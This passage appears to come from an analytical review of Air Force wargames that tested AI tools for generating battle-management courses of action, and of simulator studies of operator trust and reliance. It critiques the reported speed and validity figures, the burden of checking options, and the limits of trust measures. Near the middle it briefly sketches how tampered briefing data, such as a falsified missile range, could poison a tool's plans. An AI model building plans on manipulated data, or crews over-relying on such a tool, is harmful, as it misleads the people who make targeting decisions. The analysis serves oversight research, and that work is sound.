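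Officials and reporters have given very different figures for how much faster the software was than the operators. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, put the gain at 16-fold. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the cross-functional team, told The War Zone that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. That is a 120-fold difference in total time. Breaking Defense (2025) compared the time per option and reported a 400-fold difference.

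| Basis of the comparison | People | Software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund's summary | not given | not given | 16 |
| One operator's baseline, set against the official time for the software | about 10 minutes | under 10 seconds | over 60 |
| Claude, time for a set of options | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 |
| Breaking Defense, time for each option | 5.3 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 400 |

The last two rows use the same data and differ only in what they count. Ohlund's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. If the software took ten seconds and was sixteen times faster, the people took less than three minutes, which is not how Claude or the operator remembers it. Ohlund may have averaged over all seven tools, including slow ones, or "16 minutes" may have become "16 times faster" by the time the press statement was issued. The counts of options disagree too, since ten options against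 three is far less than a thirtyfold difference. All of these figures indicate that the software was much faster, but none is reliable enough to calculate how much time a crew would gain.

Claude's account of the options' quality was more cautious than the press release's. He said some of the software's options were not "completely viable", such as the proposal to use an infrared weapon in cloud. He told Breaking Defense that the errors were subtle, and said elsewhere that two weeks was too little time to build in checks. Mohan saw tools produce inaccurate results and miss particular messages.

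Finney said some of the errors occurred because the Air Force had not given the software weather data, which a person would consider without being told to. A gap of that kind affects many recommendations in the same way. This fits the case of the vendor for which a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, which means that one fault caused at least two-thirds of the tool's bad options. A longer list doesn't protect against such a fault, because the extra options contain it too. But an operator who knows that the tool ignores clouds can check for that mistake.

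However, operators can only catch mistakes in areas they know. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the event made him think of space and naval assets he would otherwise have overlooked, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The most useful suggestions for someone in his position are unfamiliar ones, which he is also least able to judge.

### DASH 3: writing the whole plan

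At the third event, in September 2025, seven teams again built tools, this time to "generate battle courses of action" for American, Canadian and British operators. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions. Each direction has its own risks and needs its own support, such as refuelling or attacks on air defences, so one target can lead to many plans. The problems ranged from ordinary air strikes to protecting a disabled Navy ship drifting at sea.

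The results appeared on DVIDS, the US military's media service. In this event, people took about 19 minutes and the software less than a minute. Only 48% of the people's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best tool. This is the most favourable result for AI in the series. If it held up in operations, it would change the usual advice about overruling a machine, because operators should rarely reject plans from a tool that is so much more reliable than they are.

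Ohlund gave several reasons for caution, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and allowed an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally work on classified networks with real performance data for each weapon, but here they had unclassified approximations. The 48% therefore measures performance on unfamiliar problems with unfamiliar data and under deliberate pressure, and the crews might do much better on a routine interception.

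The comparison was fair in that people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the people forgot or misremembered parts of it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. But the company with the best tool had first put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The "less than a minute" does not include the time this took. In a war the data would keep changing, so somebody would have to keep preparing it.

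The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% describes the human operators in general. Picking the best of seven tools favours whichever was lucky. If all seven really produced valid plans 90% of the time and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 97% by chance alone. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or how many plans evaluators scored. Luck could not explain the 49-point gap, but it might mean that the best tool really fails once in ten plans rather than once in 33.

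DASH 3 also did not settle whether developers had stopped their tools from proposing infrared weapons in cloud. Because of limits in the simulation, staff introduced weather by hand, for example by telling a crew that a storm had closed an airfield. This tested how crews dealt with storms, but not whether a tool could take in weather data and change its proposals. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes Finney calling weather a key focus of the event, whereas Ohlund said in the official account that it was not a primary one.

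Ohlund also reported that his team had observed no hallucinations. The official account defines these as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, which would include the invalid plans that even the best tool produced. He presumably meant something narrower, such as invented aircraft or weapons. An operator told only that the tools did not hallucinate could easily conclude that they made no mistakes.

According to the same account, trust in the AI increased steadily during the event. The evidence is participants' comments. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who serves in an AWACS squadron, began as a sceptic and came to regard some outputs as "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. She used the tool to write a first draft and then had to finish it herself, which required her to understand the plan. This is safer than picking a plan from a list, but slower. The Air Force has published no trust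 ratings from before and after the event, so it is impossible to say whether operators came to trust the good tools more than the poor ones or just came to trust AI more in general.

### The two events of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a larger experiment called Multi-DASH, or MASH. About 100 people took part, according to the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*. They included US Space Force members, who operated the tools alongside Air Force crews.

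*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* (Henley, 2026) describes how the chain worked. One tool recommended what to do about a target. A second ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could achieve each possible effect. A third added the support each pairing would need while the crew carried it out. An "orchestrator", a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory, passed data between the tools, which came from different companies.

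A chain of tools can be less reliable than any of its parts. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and any one error spoils the plan, the plan is right only 73% of the time. At 97% for each tool, it is right 91% of the time. An operator who sees only the finished plan may also find it hard to tell which step went wrong. The laboratory gave all the tools a common interface, so the screen looked the same whichever company's software was running. This makes the tools easier to learn but removes a cue that could have helped operators to trust one company's tool more than another's.

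Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, gave the most informative figure from MASH. He said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time, which is about ten minutes each. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, but it covers the whole job, including whatever people did after the software produced its options. DASH 1's seven-fold saving also covers people and software together, and is of similar size. The ratios of 120 and 400 from DASH 2 cover only the generation of options. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that once software generates options in seconds, nearly all the remaining time is human work.

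Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the laboratory, reported a remarkable increase in the number and quality of courses of action during the second week. She credited the developers' quick response to feedback, though the crews' growing experience may also have contributed. The Air Force has not released final results. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still "ongoing" but that early trends resembled those of the previous events (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026).

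The next event, also called DASH, appears to have taken place in July 2026, the date of a photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration in Latest DASH* (2026). The trade publication ExecutiveGov covered the Air Force's announcement in September. A Space Force Guardian led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation. New software from the laboratory immediately displayed measurements of each run, with and without the companies' tools, so that developers and operators could see the effect of a change.

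*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, Henley's official account, contains no figures for speed or accuracy. Frost said the data and direct observation showed that battle managers face the same basic mental challenges in air and space, and that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental capacity. The photograph from July shows laboratory staff analysing data on operators' workload, so measurements exist, but the Air Force has not released them.

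Ohlund said that the experiment focused on game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what an opponent does, and that crews will increasingly face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real battle management, but they will make the tools harder to score. Evaluators who agree that an infrared weapon is a bad choice in cloud may still disagree about whether to risk a tanker to keep two fighters on patrol, so a figure such as "97% valid" would depend on which evaluators the Air Force asked.

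### How long it takes to check the options

More than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems is roughly 300 options for each problem. Suppose that 3% of them are invalid, as with the best tool in DASH 3, and that a person needs 30 seconds to check one. Nine of the 300 options would then be invalid, and checking all 300 would take one person 150 minutes. Five people sharing the work equally would need half an hour, and an enemy aircraft 20 minutes away from a tanker would arrive before they finished. This illustration combines figures from two different tasks with an invented checking time, so it is not an estimate of what happened at either event.

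A crew would not need to check all 300 options. The tools rank them, so an operator can start at the top and accept the first one that passes a check. If the invalid options are scattered at random through the list, this takes less than 45 seconds on average, even when 30% of the options are invalid. The risk is then that the check fails to catch an invalid option. The next table gives the chance that the accepted option is invalid, assuming that the operator never rejects a valid one.

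| Share of invalid options that the check catches | Tool with 3% invalid options | Tool with 30% invalid options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 30% |
| One third | 2% | 22% |
| Two thirds | 1% | 13% |

The operator's check makes little difference in absolute terms with the better tool. The other tool is about as reliable as the vendor's tool in DASH 2 before its correction, and with it even a fairly good check lets through one bad option in eight. Claude said the errors were subtle, and a 30-second check is likely to miss subtle errors.

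The assumption that invalid options are scattered at random is also optimistic. For example, a tool that ignores cloud may consistently rank infrared weapons too high, which would put invalid options at the top of the list, where the operator starts.

If crews accept the first option that passes, they never look at most of the 300. Ohlund defends generating so many because only some courses of action are carried out and the rest keep possibilities open as the battle develops. That is reasonable if the options differ. The published accounts do not explain how the analysts counted them, and 300 plans might include 40 that are identical except for which tanker refuels the fighters. A short list of plans that differ in important ways, each with its main assumption beside it, could be more useful to a crew than a complete list and would be much easier to check.

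### The case for the tools

The officials' main argument is that crews are already overloaded. The Air Force has become better at delivering data to decision-makers, and in *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack From 10 Minutes* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund asks whether people will reach a limit beyond which a machine has to handle the rest. If that is right, the alternative to imperfect software is a tired person who has forgotten much of the briefing. The operators' own plans failed more often than not in DASH 3, which supports this argument. A tool that is wrong quite often can still help a crew that would otherwise have no plan in time.

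A second argument is that software can widen the range of options by searching every service's capabilities, including ones no one in the crew has worked with. Air battle managers do not have the authority to order a cyber or space operation, but they can prepare the option for a commander who does.

Events outside the laboratory lend some support to the argument for speed. During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, Air Force Special Operations Command used AI tools to warn drones and crewed aircraft about threats. The command's head, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, told a Senate committee that people had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence to a crew (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). The tools converted the relevant data to a lower classification and made it available in the cockpit in two or three seconds.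 Conley said the command had data indicating that this had saved many aircraft, but he did not give a number.

The system Conley described delivers information and leaves the crew to decide what to do, so it is not evidence that AI-generated courses of action work in combat. It does show how much a delay can matter, because a threat warning may be useless after 20 minutes. The software can also fail to pass on a threat, in which case the pilot sees a clear screen and has nothing to question.

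All the officials insist that a person will make the final decision, but what that involves may change. Ohlund distinguishes a human in the loop, who helps to create the options, from a human on the loop, who makes "some final decisions" after the computer has done all the recommending, sorting and prioritising. Finney says that people will always decide last, which is compatible with either role. If crews move from the first role to the second because the tools have proved fast, they will lose the understanding that comes from building a plan, and they may become less able to catch errors just as the Air Force comes to depend more on that ability.

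### What the published results leave out

The Air Force has not published how often crews accepted a bad option or rejected a good one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operators relied on the tools too much, too little or about right. The software's speed and accuracy don't settle this, because knowing that a tool is right 97% of the time doesn't show how crews respond when it is wrong. The published results also lack a comparison of the plans crews chose with the tools' help, the plans they made on their own and the software's top recommendations. This comparison would show whether crews using the software chose better plans than either produced alone, or whether they chose worse plans than the software's first choices.

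The organisers probably have most of the data they need to work this out. Evaluators have judged which options were valid, and by July 2026 the laboratory's software was measuring each run as it happened. The organisers would only have to match the evaluators' judgement of each option with the crew's response to it. Simulator studies of trust routinely collect such data, usually from people with much less experience.

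Even then, the setting might make the crews look more careful than they would be on duty. At MASH the Air Force asked operators to act as expert evaluators, stress-test the tools' reasoning and report its limits to developers sitting behind them. People told to find faults check more than people who want to get through a shift. Studying a crew that has used the same tool for six months without a serious error would be a better test of over-reliance.

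Workload is another gap in the evidence. The Human Performance Wing collected data on it during DASH 2 and again in July 2026, and officials say the tools free up mental capacity. But a tool can make it easier to think up options while adding the work of checking them, so an average over the whole run might hide a difficult few minutes just before the decision to fire. A useful result would give workload for each stage of the task, the number of crews and the variation between them.

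No technical report or peer-reviewed paper on these events appears to be public, although the Defense Department's technical archive may hold one. The figures come from press releases and from interviews with the people who ran the experiments and want the programme to continue. The figures may still be accurate, and Ohlund and Claude volunteered most of the important caveats. But no outsider has been able to check how the evaluators decided what was valid, or whether they knew if a plan came from a person or from software.

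None of the published accounts mentions an enemy compromising a tool or anyone secretly altering its data. Some scenarios included cyber and electromagnetic problems, but as part of the battle that the crew had to plan for. The 97% result depended on data that a company had carefully cleaned beforehand, conditions very unlike an attack. If an attacker had added 50 kilometres to one missile's range in the briefing spreadsheet, the tool would have reproduced the false figure exactly and built plans around it. An operator who checked those plans against the same spreadsheet would not have found the error.

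## Two simulator studies of reported trust and actual use

The Air Force has published no trust ratings from its experiments and no record of how crews responded to good and bad options. Simulator researchers have collected both, and two recent studies appear to disagree. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 28 people, half of them military pilots, direct uncrewed aircraft from an F-16 simulator. Participants reported much more trust when the advice was accurate than when it was misleading, and they followed it more often. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory automation that they could switch on or off. The aviators' reported trust did not predict whether they used the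 automation.

No air battle managers took part in either study. The F-16 participants did do one part of the job, judging whether each track on a screen was a real target or a decoy.

### A trust rating entered during the mission

People usually fill in a trust questionnaire after the task, so an error in the eighth minute of a mission can affect how much they say they trusted the aid in the third minute.

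Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, devised the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) to avoid this problem. Operators give a single rating of their trust in the system's recommendations, from 1 (none) to 5 (total), and can change it at any moment. In the original version, one key raised the rating by a point, another lowered it and a third confirmed it. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after the last entry, and a researcher gave a spoken reminder if the participant ignored it for a minute. Researchers assume each rating holds until the next one, so they can pair it with what the operator does in between.

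A single trust rating cannot show whether an operator doubts the aid's data, its reasoning or its suitability for the mission. It also depends on operators entering it. Participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them, which may have added to their workload. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*. They report that one participant refused to update the rating and two did not answer the prompts reliably, and they excluded six more whose ratings hardly varied. Nine of the 31 volunteers therefore could not be used to compare high trust with low trust, even though they were in a quiet laboratory and not under attack.

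### The first test, on drone search and rescue

Hartzler and colleagues analysed data from 28 of those volunteers, 13 of whom had some aviation experience. The participants used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software suggested flight paths, and every three minutes it switched between good suggestions and poor ones, which led out of the search area or through smoke. Nobody told the participants about the switches. They could open a suggestion before deciding, or accept or reject the whole set without opening any.

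The software presented 841 sets of suggestions over the four missions, and participants opened 81% of them. They rejected 96 of the unopened sets, accepted 23 and left the rest unanswered. The researchers treated accepting a set unread as a sign of high trust and rejecting it unread as a sign of very low trust. This behaviour was modestly associated with the live rating (an effect size of 0.26, where 0.3 conventionally counts as medium). The 28 participants accepted only 23 sets unread, so there was very little high-trust behaviour for the rating to predict.

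Opening the suggestions often helped participants tell good ones from poor ones on a simple map. Acceptance then averaged 0.71 for good suggestions and 0.26 for poor ones. Hartzler and colleagues think people checked so often because the task left them time. An air battle manager with several contacts closing at once may not have that time, and the check may be harder than seeing whether a line crosses a patch of smoke.

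The quality of the first suggestions had some effect on trust and use. In the opening three minutes, trust averaged 2.98 when the suggestions were good and 2.66 when they were poor. Participants who began with poor suggestions also rejected more of the good ones over the whole mission. But trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with how well participants did the job.

A software fault makes some of these results harder to interpret, because participants might have been right to reject a "good" suggestion. The software calculated each path from the drone's position at the time and did not update the path as the drone moved. The drones flew at 25 metres a second, so a participant who accepted a path after 30 seconds sent the drone 750 metres back to where the path began.

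### Real targets and decoys from an F-16 cockpit

Scielzo and Lin used the rating in a more realistic setting. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defences while directing four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet mounted in the cockpit. Fourteen participants were military pilots who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and the other 14 had almost no flying experience. In two of the missions, some of the fishing boats in the area turned hostile and participants had to steer around them, which was meant to raise workload.

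Each mission contained five tracks, each either a real target or a decoy. The tablet combined the sensor readings of the four aircraft into a confidence score for each track, and participants had orders to treat any score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made some scores accurate and others misleading. A participant who doubted a score could open the readings from each aircraft and check the calculation. After the participant attacked or dismissed a track, the tablet reported the correct answer.

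The live rating was now on the tablet and blinked if the participant didn't touch it for 45 seconds. For much of their analysis, Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings entered soon after a report. Mean weighted trust was 3.82 in the missions they classed as good and 2.37 in those they classed as bad. Participants also followed the recommendations more often and identified more tracks correctly in the good missions.

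Trust therefore moved in the right direction, but this does not show that it was well calibrated. No one has established how reliable an aid should be to deserve a trust rating of 4, so a rating of 3.82 could be too high, too low or about right. In the missions with misleading scores, people trusted the advice less and followed it less but still made more mistakes, because doubting the scores did not help them identify the real tracks.

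### Did the first recommendations fix people's trust?

Scielzo and Lin concluded that the first recommendations of a mission anchored trust, and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly affect it. They also thought that trust reset with each new mission. If anchoring is that strong, operators may keep giving a good rating to an aid that works for the first half of a shift and then fails.

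However, the paper gives two incompatible accounts of what the participants saw.

| Mission | Advice according to the results section | Advice according to the design table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three bad, then two good | Three bad, then two good |
| 2 | All good | All good |
| 3 | Three good, then two bad | All bad |
| 4 | All bad | Two good, then three bad |

The "good" missions in the analysis are 2 and 3. According to the results section, eight of their ten recommendations were good, compared with two of ten in the "bad" missions. The design table instead gives a split of five to four, which could hardly produce such a large difference in trust. The most likely explanation is that the table swaps missions 3 and 4. Even with that corrected, the table would give the mixed mission that began well two good recommendations instead of three.

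That one recommendation matters for the claim about anchoring. If the mission that turned bad began with three good recommendations out of five, most of its advice was good, and people might have trusted it for that reason alone. For example, trust might depend only on the latest report, at 4 after good advice and 2 after bad. It would then average 4.0 for the mission with only good advice, 3.2 for the one that turned bad, 2.8 for the one that improved and 2.0 for the one with only bad advice. Missions that started well would average higher trust than missions that started badly, even without anchoring.

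Scielzo and Lin found no significant difference between the two missions that started well, or between the two that started badly. Judging by the spread of the ratings, their tests would probably have detected a gap of 0.8, as in the example, but could easily have missed one of 0.4. Some anchoring is therefore likely, but it may be weaker than they suggest. If the mission really had only two good recommendations, their case is much stronger, because trust stayed high although most of the advice was bad. A more direct test would compare ratings from the same mission before and after the advice changed.

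### Trust and performance in the F-16 study

The live rating did not correlate significantly with compliance (the share of recommendations that participants followed) or accuracy (the share of tracks they identified correctly). A questionnaire that participants filled in after each mission correlated at 0.48 with compliance and 0.41 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 23% of the variation in compliance and 17% of the variation in accuracy.

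These correlations don't show that trust improved performance. Judging by the number of cases, Scielzo and Lin pooled missions with good and bad advice. Good advice would raise trust, compliance and accuracy together even if trust had no effect on the other two. To isolate the effect of trust, they would have to compare people who received the same advice but trusted it to different degrees.

The same reasoning makes the result for the live rating puzzling. Both the rating and accuracy were much higher in the good missions, so a pooled analysis should have found a clear correlation. Scielzo and Lin may have calculated this correlation differently, perhaps separately for each mission, but they do not explain the discrepancy. They also write in their discussion that both trust measures were related to performance, which contradicts their results for the live rating.

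Some data also appear to be missing. The 28 participants should have produced data from 112 missions, but the trust statistics imply that the analysis covered about 88. The analysis also appears to treat missions as independent, although each person flew several. People who give high ratings in one mission tend to give them in the next, so a test that ignores this can be misleading.

CAE USA, a company that sells military training and simulation, funded the study and employs both authors. It built the tablet interface and the experimenters' control station, and its staff helped to devise the CONS and co-wrote both earlier papers about it. Scielzo and Lin recommend using the rating in future research. They published results that do not favour it, including the lack of a link with performance, but an independent team has more reason to look for its faults.

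### Inferring trust from heart rate and gaze

Scielzo and Lin hoped to use a wrist sensor to find a measure that did not require an answer, which would solve the problem of ignored prompts. But the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal and the experimenters made mistakes in collecting the data, so only the pilots' heart rates were usable.

They compared heart rate in the 30 seconds before and after each report on a track with heart rate during the rest of the mission. On a logarithmic scale relative to each pilot's own average, heart rate was −0.03 near the reports and −0.01 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. The difference is statistically significant, but even a tiny difference can be significant when there are thousands of readings. If the readings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reading from near a report would be lower than one from elsewhere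 about 52% of the time, so the difference would be useless for judging one pilot at one moment.

The comparison is also weak evidence about trust. Scielzo and Lin pooled reports that confirmed the pilot's decision, which should have raised trust, with reports that contradicted it, which should have lowered it. Even a large difference would have shown only that a pilot's heart activity changes around an attack, when the pilot is busy anyway.

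Gibbs and colleagues analyzed gaze instead, using eye-tracking data from the drone study. They divided each of the 22 participants' live ratings into high and low and mapped where the person had looked in the 30 seconds before each rating. People tended to concentrate on a few parts of the screen before giving high ratings. Their gaze wandered more before low ratings, perhaps because they were checking what the software was doing.

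Gibbs and colleagues then trained a program to recognise low trust from gaze. The best version was right 76% of the time, which they regard as evidence that the method is viable. But it labelled every low-trust moment as low, and 76% of the moments it labelled low were low. A program that always answered "low trust" would get the same three results if 76% of the test cases were low. The best version must therefore have recognised almost none of the high-trust moments. The more flexible models were right 70% to 74% of the time, which is worse than always answering "low trust". A model trained on some people and tested on others also performed poorly, which means that each operator would need individual calibration.

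Gaze is an ambiguous sign of reliance. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that some researchers treat looking at an aid as a sign of depending on it. But an older study by Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. A manager who looks at a recommendation for ten seconds may be about to follow it or may be checking it for mistakes.

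### What a trust questionnaire measures

Questionnaires have a longer record than the live rating. Ranes and colleagues used a common one, a checklist from 2000 with 12 statements about trust and distrust. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still works for modern AI applications. People reported more trust when an application was described as performing well or having integrity, so the scale responds as it should. Its agreement with related measures was less consistent. The researchers expected people who generally tend to trust machines to score higher, but in one of the two studies this held reliably only for applications that performed well.

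McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version, short enough to use between phases of an exercise. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, this version predicted people's intention to rely on a system, which is not the same as actually using it.

The questionnaire in the F-16 study has 12 items on qualities such as dependability, predictability and responsiveness. Answers to some of the positive items correlated as highly as 0.98, so participants were nearly repeating themselves, and Scielzo and Lin sensibly merged those items into one score. The merged score correlated at 0.59 with the live rating. They took this as evidence that the two measure the same thing, but the two share only about a third of their variation. The questionnaire also covered the uncrewed aircraft in general, while the important decision in each mission was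 whether to believe the score for a track. A participant could reasonably have admired how the aircraft flew but distrusted the scores.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a guide to the available measures, distinguishes between judgements of how trustworthy a system is, attitudes of trust, and trusting behaviour. A questionnaire can validly measure a judgement or an attitude and still fail to predict behaviour.

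### The Army's study of 17 aviators

Ranes and colleagues tested that prediction with aviators who had about 2,200 flight hours on average. Each aviator performed four jobs at once on a computer: keeping a target centred with a joystick, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They completed four trials of about five minutes each. Automation was available for every job, and the researchers set its reliability at 70% in two trials and 90% in the other two.

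By the study's own definitions, reliance is the amount of time the automation was switched on, delegation is switching it on without being asked, and compliance is switching it on after a prompt. The prompt appeared when the aviator's performance on a job fell below a set level. All three terms concern handing a job to the automation, whereas an operator in battle management usually keeps the job and accepts or rejects a proposal.

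The aviators completed a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust technology before the trials, and the 12-item checklist after each trial. Those who scored higher on the questionnaire also tended to score higher on the checklist. Neither score significantly predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. The automation's reliability did not predict use either.

The job did make a difference. Each aviator had four opportunities to delegate each job, one per trial, which makes 68 in total.

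| Job | Trials in which the aviator delegated it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 | 87% |
| Tracking the target | 51 of 68 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 of 68 | 37% |
| Monitoring systems | 24 of 68 | 35% |

Ranes and colleagues suggest that people hand over jobs that need continuous attention. If air battle managers do the same, they may be quicker to let software track fuel across a dozen fighters than to let it answer an occasional radio call.

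Higher workload predicted compliance, with aviators' earlier workload ratings averaging 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Aviators used the automation for longer when they delegated to it on their own initiative than when they complied with a prompt, which Ranes and colleagues take as evidence that people stick with automation they have chosen for themselves. Some of the difference may have a simpler explanation, because a prompt appears only after performance has slipped, so an aviator who waits for it has less of the trial left in which to use the automation.

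Ten percentage points more time with the automation on corresponded to an improvement of about one point in the task score. More use did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because the aviators kept watching what the automation did. The Air Force officials who say that AI tools free up mental capacity would need to show that their crews don't have the same experience.

Using the 70% version as much as the 90% version may not have been over-reliance, although it looks like poor calibration. An aviator with four jobs to do may perform one of them worse than a 70% reliable machine would. The difference in reliability was also hard to notice in five minutes. For example, if an aviator saw ten automated actions in each trial, the 90% version would make at least as many errors as the 70% version about one time in five. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both versions were good enough for the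 purpose.

The sample is too small to prove that trust has no effect. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a real correlation of 0.3. The trials were also short, and the aviators had nothing to lose, so the study lacked the vulnerability that is part of Lee and See's definition of trust.

### Why the two studies found different things

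Other research suggests that the Army's result is not just due to its small sample. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed earlier studies and found that the average correlation between people's trust in automation and their use of it was "quite low". It also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability, in which higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised use.

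That second finding helps to explain the disagreement. Scielzo and Lin made a large change that was easy to notice, since the scores went from mostly right to mostly wrong and a report corrected every mistake. In the Army study, reliability moved by 20 percentage points, and the aviators had to notice the change themselves while doing four jobs. A change large enough to affect use should affect trust even more.

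The studies also address different questions. The F-16 results are mainly about how the same people respond to better and worse advice, while the Army's are partly about whether trusting people use automation more than sceptical people do. Both findings can be true, because a cautious officer and an enthusiastic one may both lose trust when an aid starts to fail, even if their usual trust ratings don't predict which of them uses it more.

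| | Scielzo and Lin | Ranes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience | 17 Army aviators |
| What the aid did | Scored tracks as targets or decoys | Took over one of four jobs |
| Difference in quality | From mostly right to mostly wrong | 90% or 70% reliable |
| Feedback | A report after every decision | None beyond what the aviator noticed |
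| Trust and use | Correlation of 0.48 for the questionnaire, none reliable for the live rating | No reliable relationship |

The Army aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they were busy. But in one of the four F-16 missions, people who reported a higher workload followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer tracks correctly. The other three missions showed no significant relationship. Accepting automation in the Army task gave aviators one less thing to do, whereas an F-16 participant who received a recommendation still had to carry out the attack. The F-16 mission that showed a relationship also began with bad advice, so people who noticed this may have worked harder and followed less of it.

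Muir and Moray's older study found a high positive correlation between trust and use. Their operators rejected automation they distrusted and did the task by hand, which appeals only to people who have time for it and feel able to do the job. Patton's three experiments, two of which involved detecting hostile ships, support this, since people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. An air battle manager who trusts an aid moderately may therefore ignore it on a routine interception but follow it closely when the problem involves satellites or Navy missiles, which the manager knows little about.

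### What a commander could infer from a rating

Suppose a commander sees only each crew member's live trust rating, and one manager's rating is 4 while another's is 2. Based on these studies, the commander should not conclude that the first manager will follow the aid more often. The two may use the scale differently, have different tasks or differ in how confident they are in their own judgement.

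A change in one person's rating is more informative, because it may mean that the aid has started to fail. As a rough estimate from the F-16 figures, a commander who called the aid good when a person's average rating for the mission was above 3.1, and bad when it was below, would be right about 82% of the time. This assumes that ratings follow a bell curve with the spread that the study implies.

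That figure comes from an experiment in which half the missions were bad. If the aid performs badly in only five missions out of 100, about four of those five would produce a low rating, but so would about 17 of the 95 good missions. Only about one low rating in five would then point to a faulty aid. This could justify a quick technical check, but would be a weak reason to switch the aid off during an engagement. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because participants learned the correct answer after every decision, while a manager who sends fighters after a distant contact may not find out for a long time whether the identification was right.

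A steady high rating is even less informative. It could mean that the aid is working, that the manager has not noticed a failure, that the manager formed an opinion from good early advice and has not revised it, or that the manager has stopped updating the rating.

To judge whether managers rely on the aid appropriately, the commander needs to know how often they accept its correct advice and how often they accept its incorrect advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance while accounting for whether the advice was correct, and concluded that trust measurements cannot substitute for this. A manager who accepts 95% of correct recommendations and 90% of incorrect ones relies on the aid too much, whatever their trust rating. Twenty of the studies tested novices and only two tested people with experience of the task or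 of AI, so there is little evidence on what percentages to expect from a trained crew.

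## Teaching operators what an AI teammate does well and badly

Air forces could help crews reject bad recommendations by teaching them beforehand how an AI aid behaves. Researchers have tested this kind of teaching on video-game players and university students, and have studied how fighter pilots respond when one of several drones misbehaves. None of the studies included air battle managers. Telling people about an AI teammate changed how they used it or how much they said they trusted it, but did not measurably improve their results. The content of the teaching matters a lot, because a crew can know how often an aid fails without knowing when it fails.

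### An aid that fails in cloud

Suppose an aid chooses the right weapon 95% of the time in clear weather and 55% of the time in cloud, perhaps because it recommends infrared weapons in both. If 80 of every 100 problems arise in clear weather, the aid gets 87 right. An air battle manager who alone would choose correctly 75% of the time in either condition should follow the aid every time if they know only its overall accuracy of 87%.

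A manager who knows that the aid does worse in cloud can do better. Nine of the aid's 13 bad recommendations fall among the 20 cloudy problems. A manager with time to check only 20 recommendations will look at two or three bad ones on average if they pick at random, but nine if they pick the cloudy problems. Even without checking any, a manager who follows the aid in clear weather and their own judgement in cloud will get 91 problems right instead of 87.

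The average also changes with the weather. In a week when 80 of 100 problems arise in cloud, the same aid gets only 63 right, fewer than the manager would alone. A crew relying on a reliability figure from a clear-weather exercise would therefore badly overestimate the aid in cloud.

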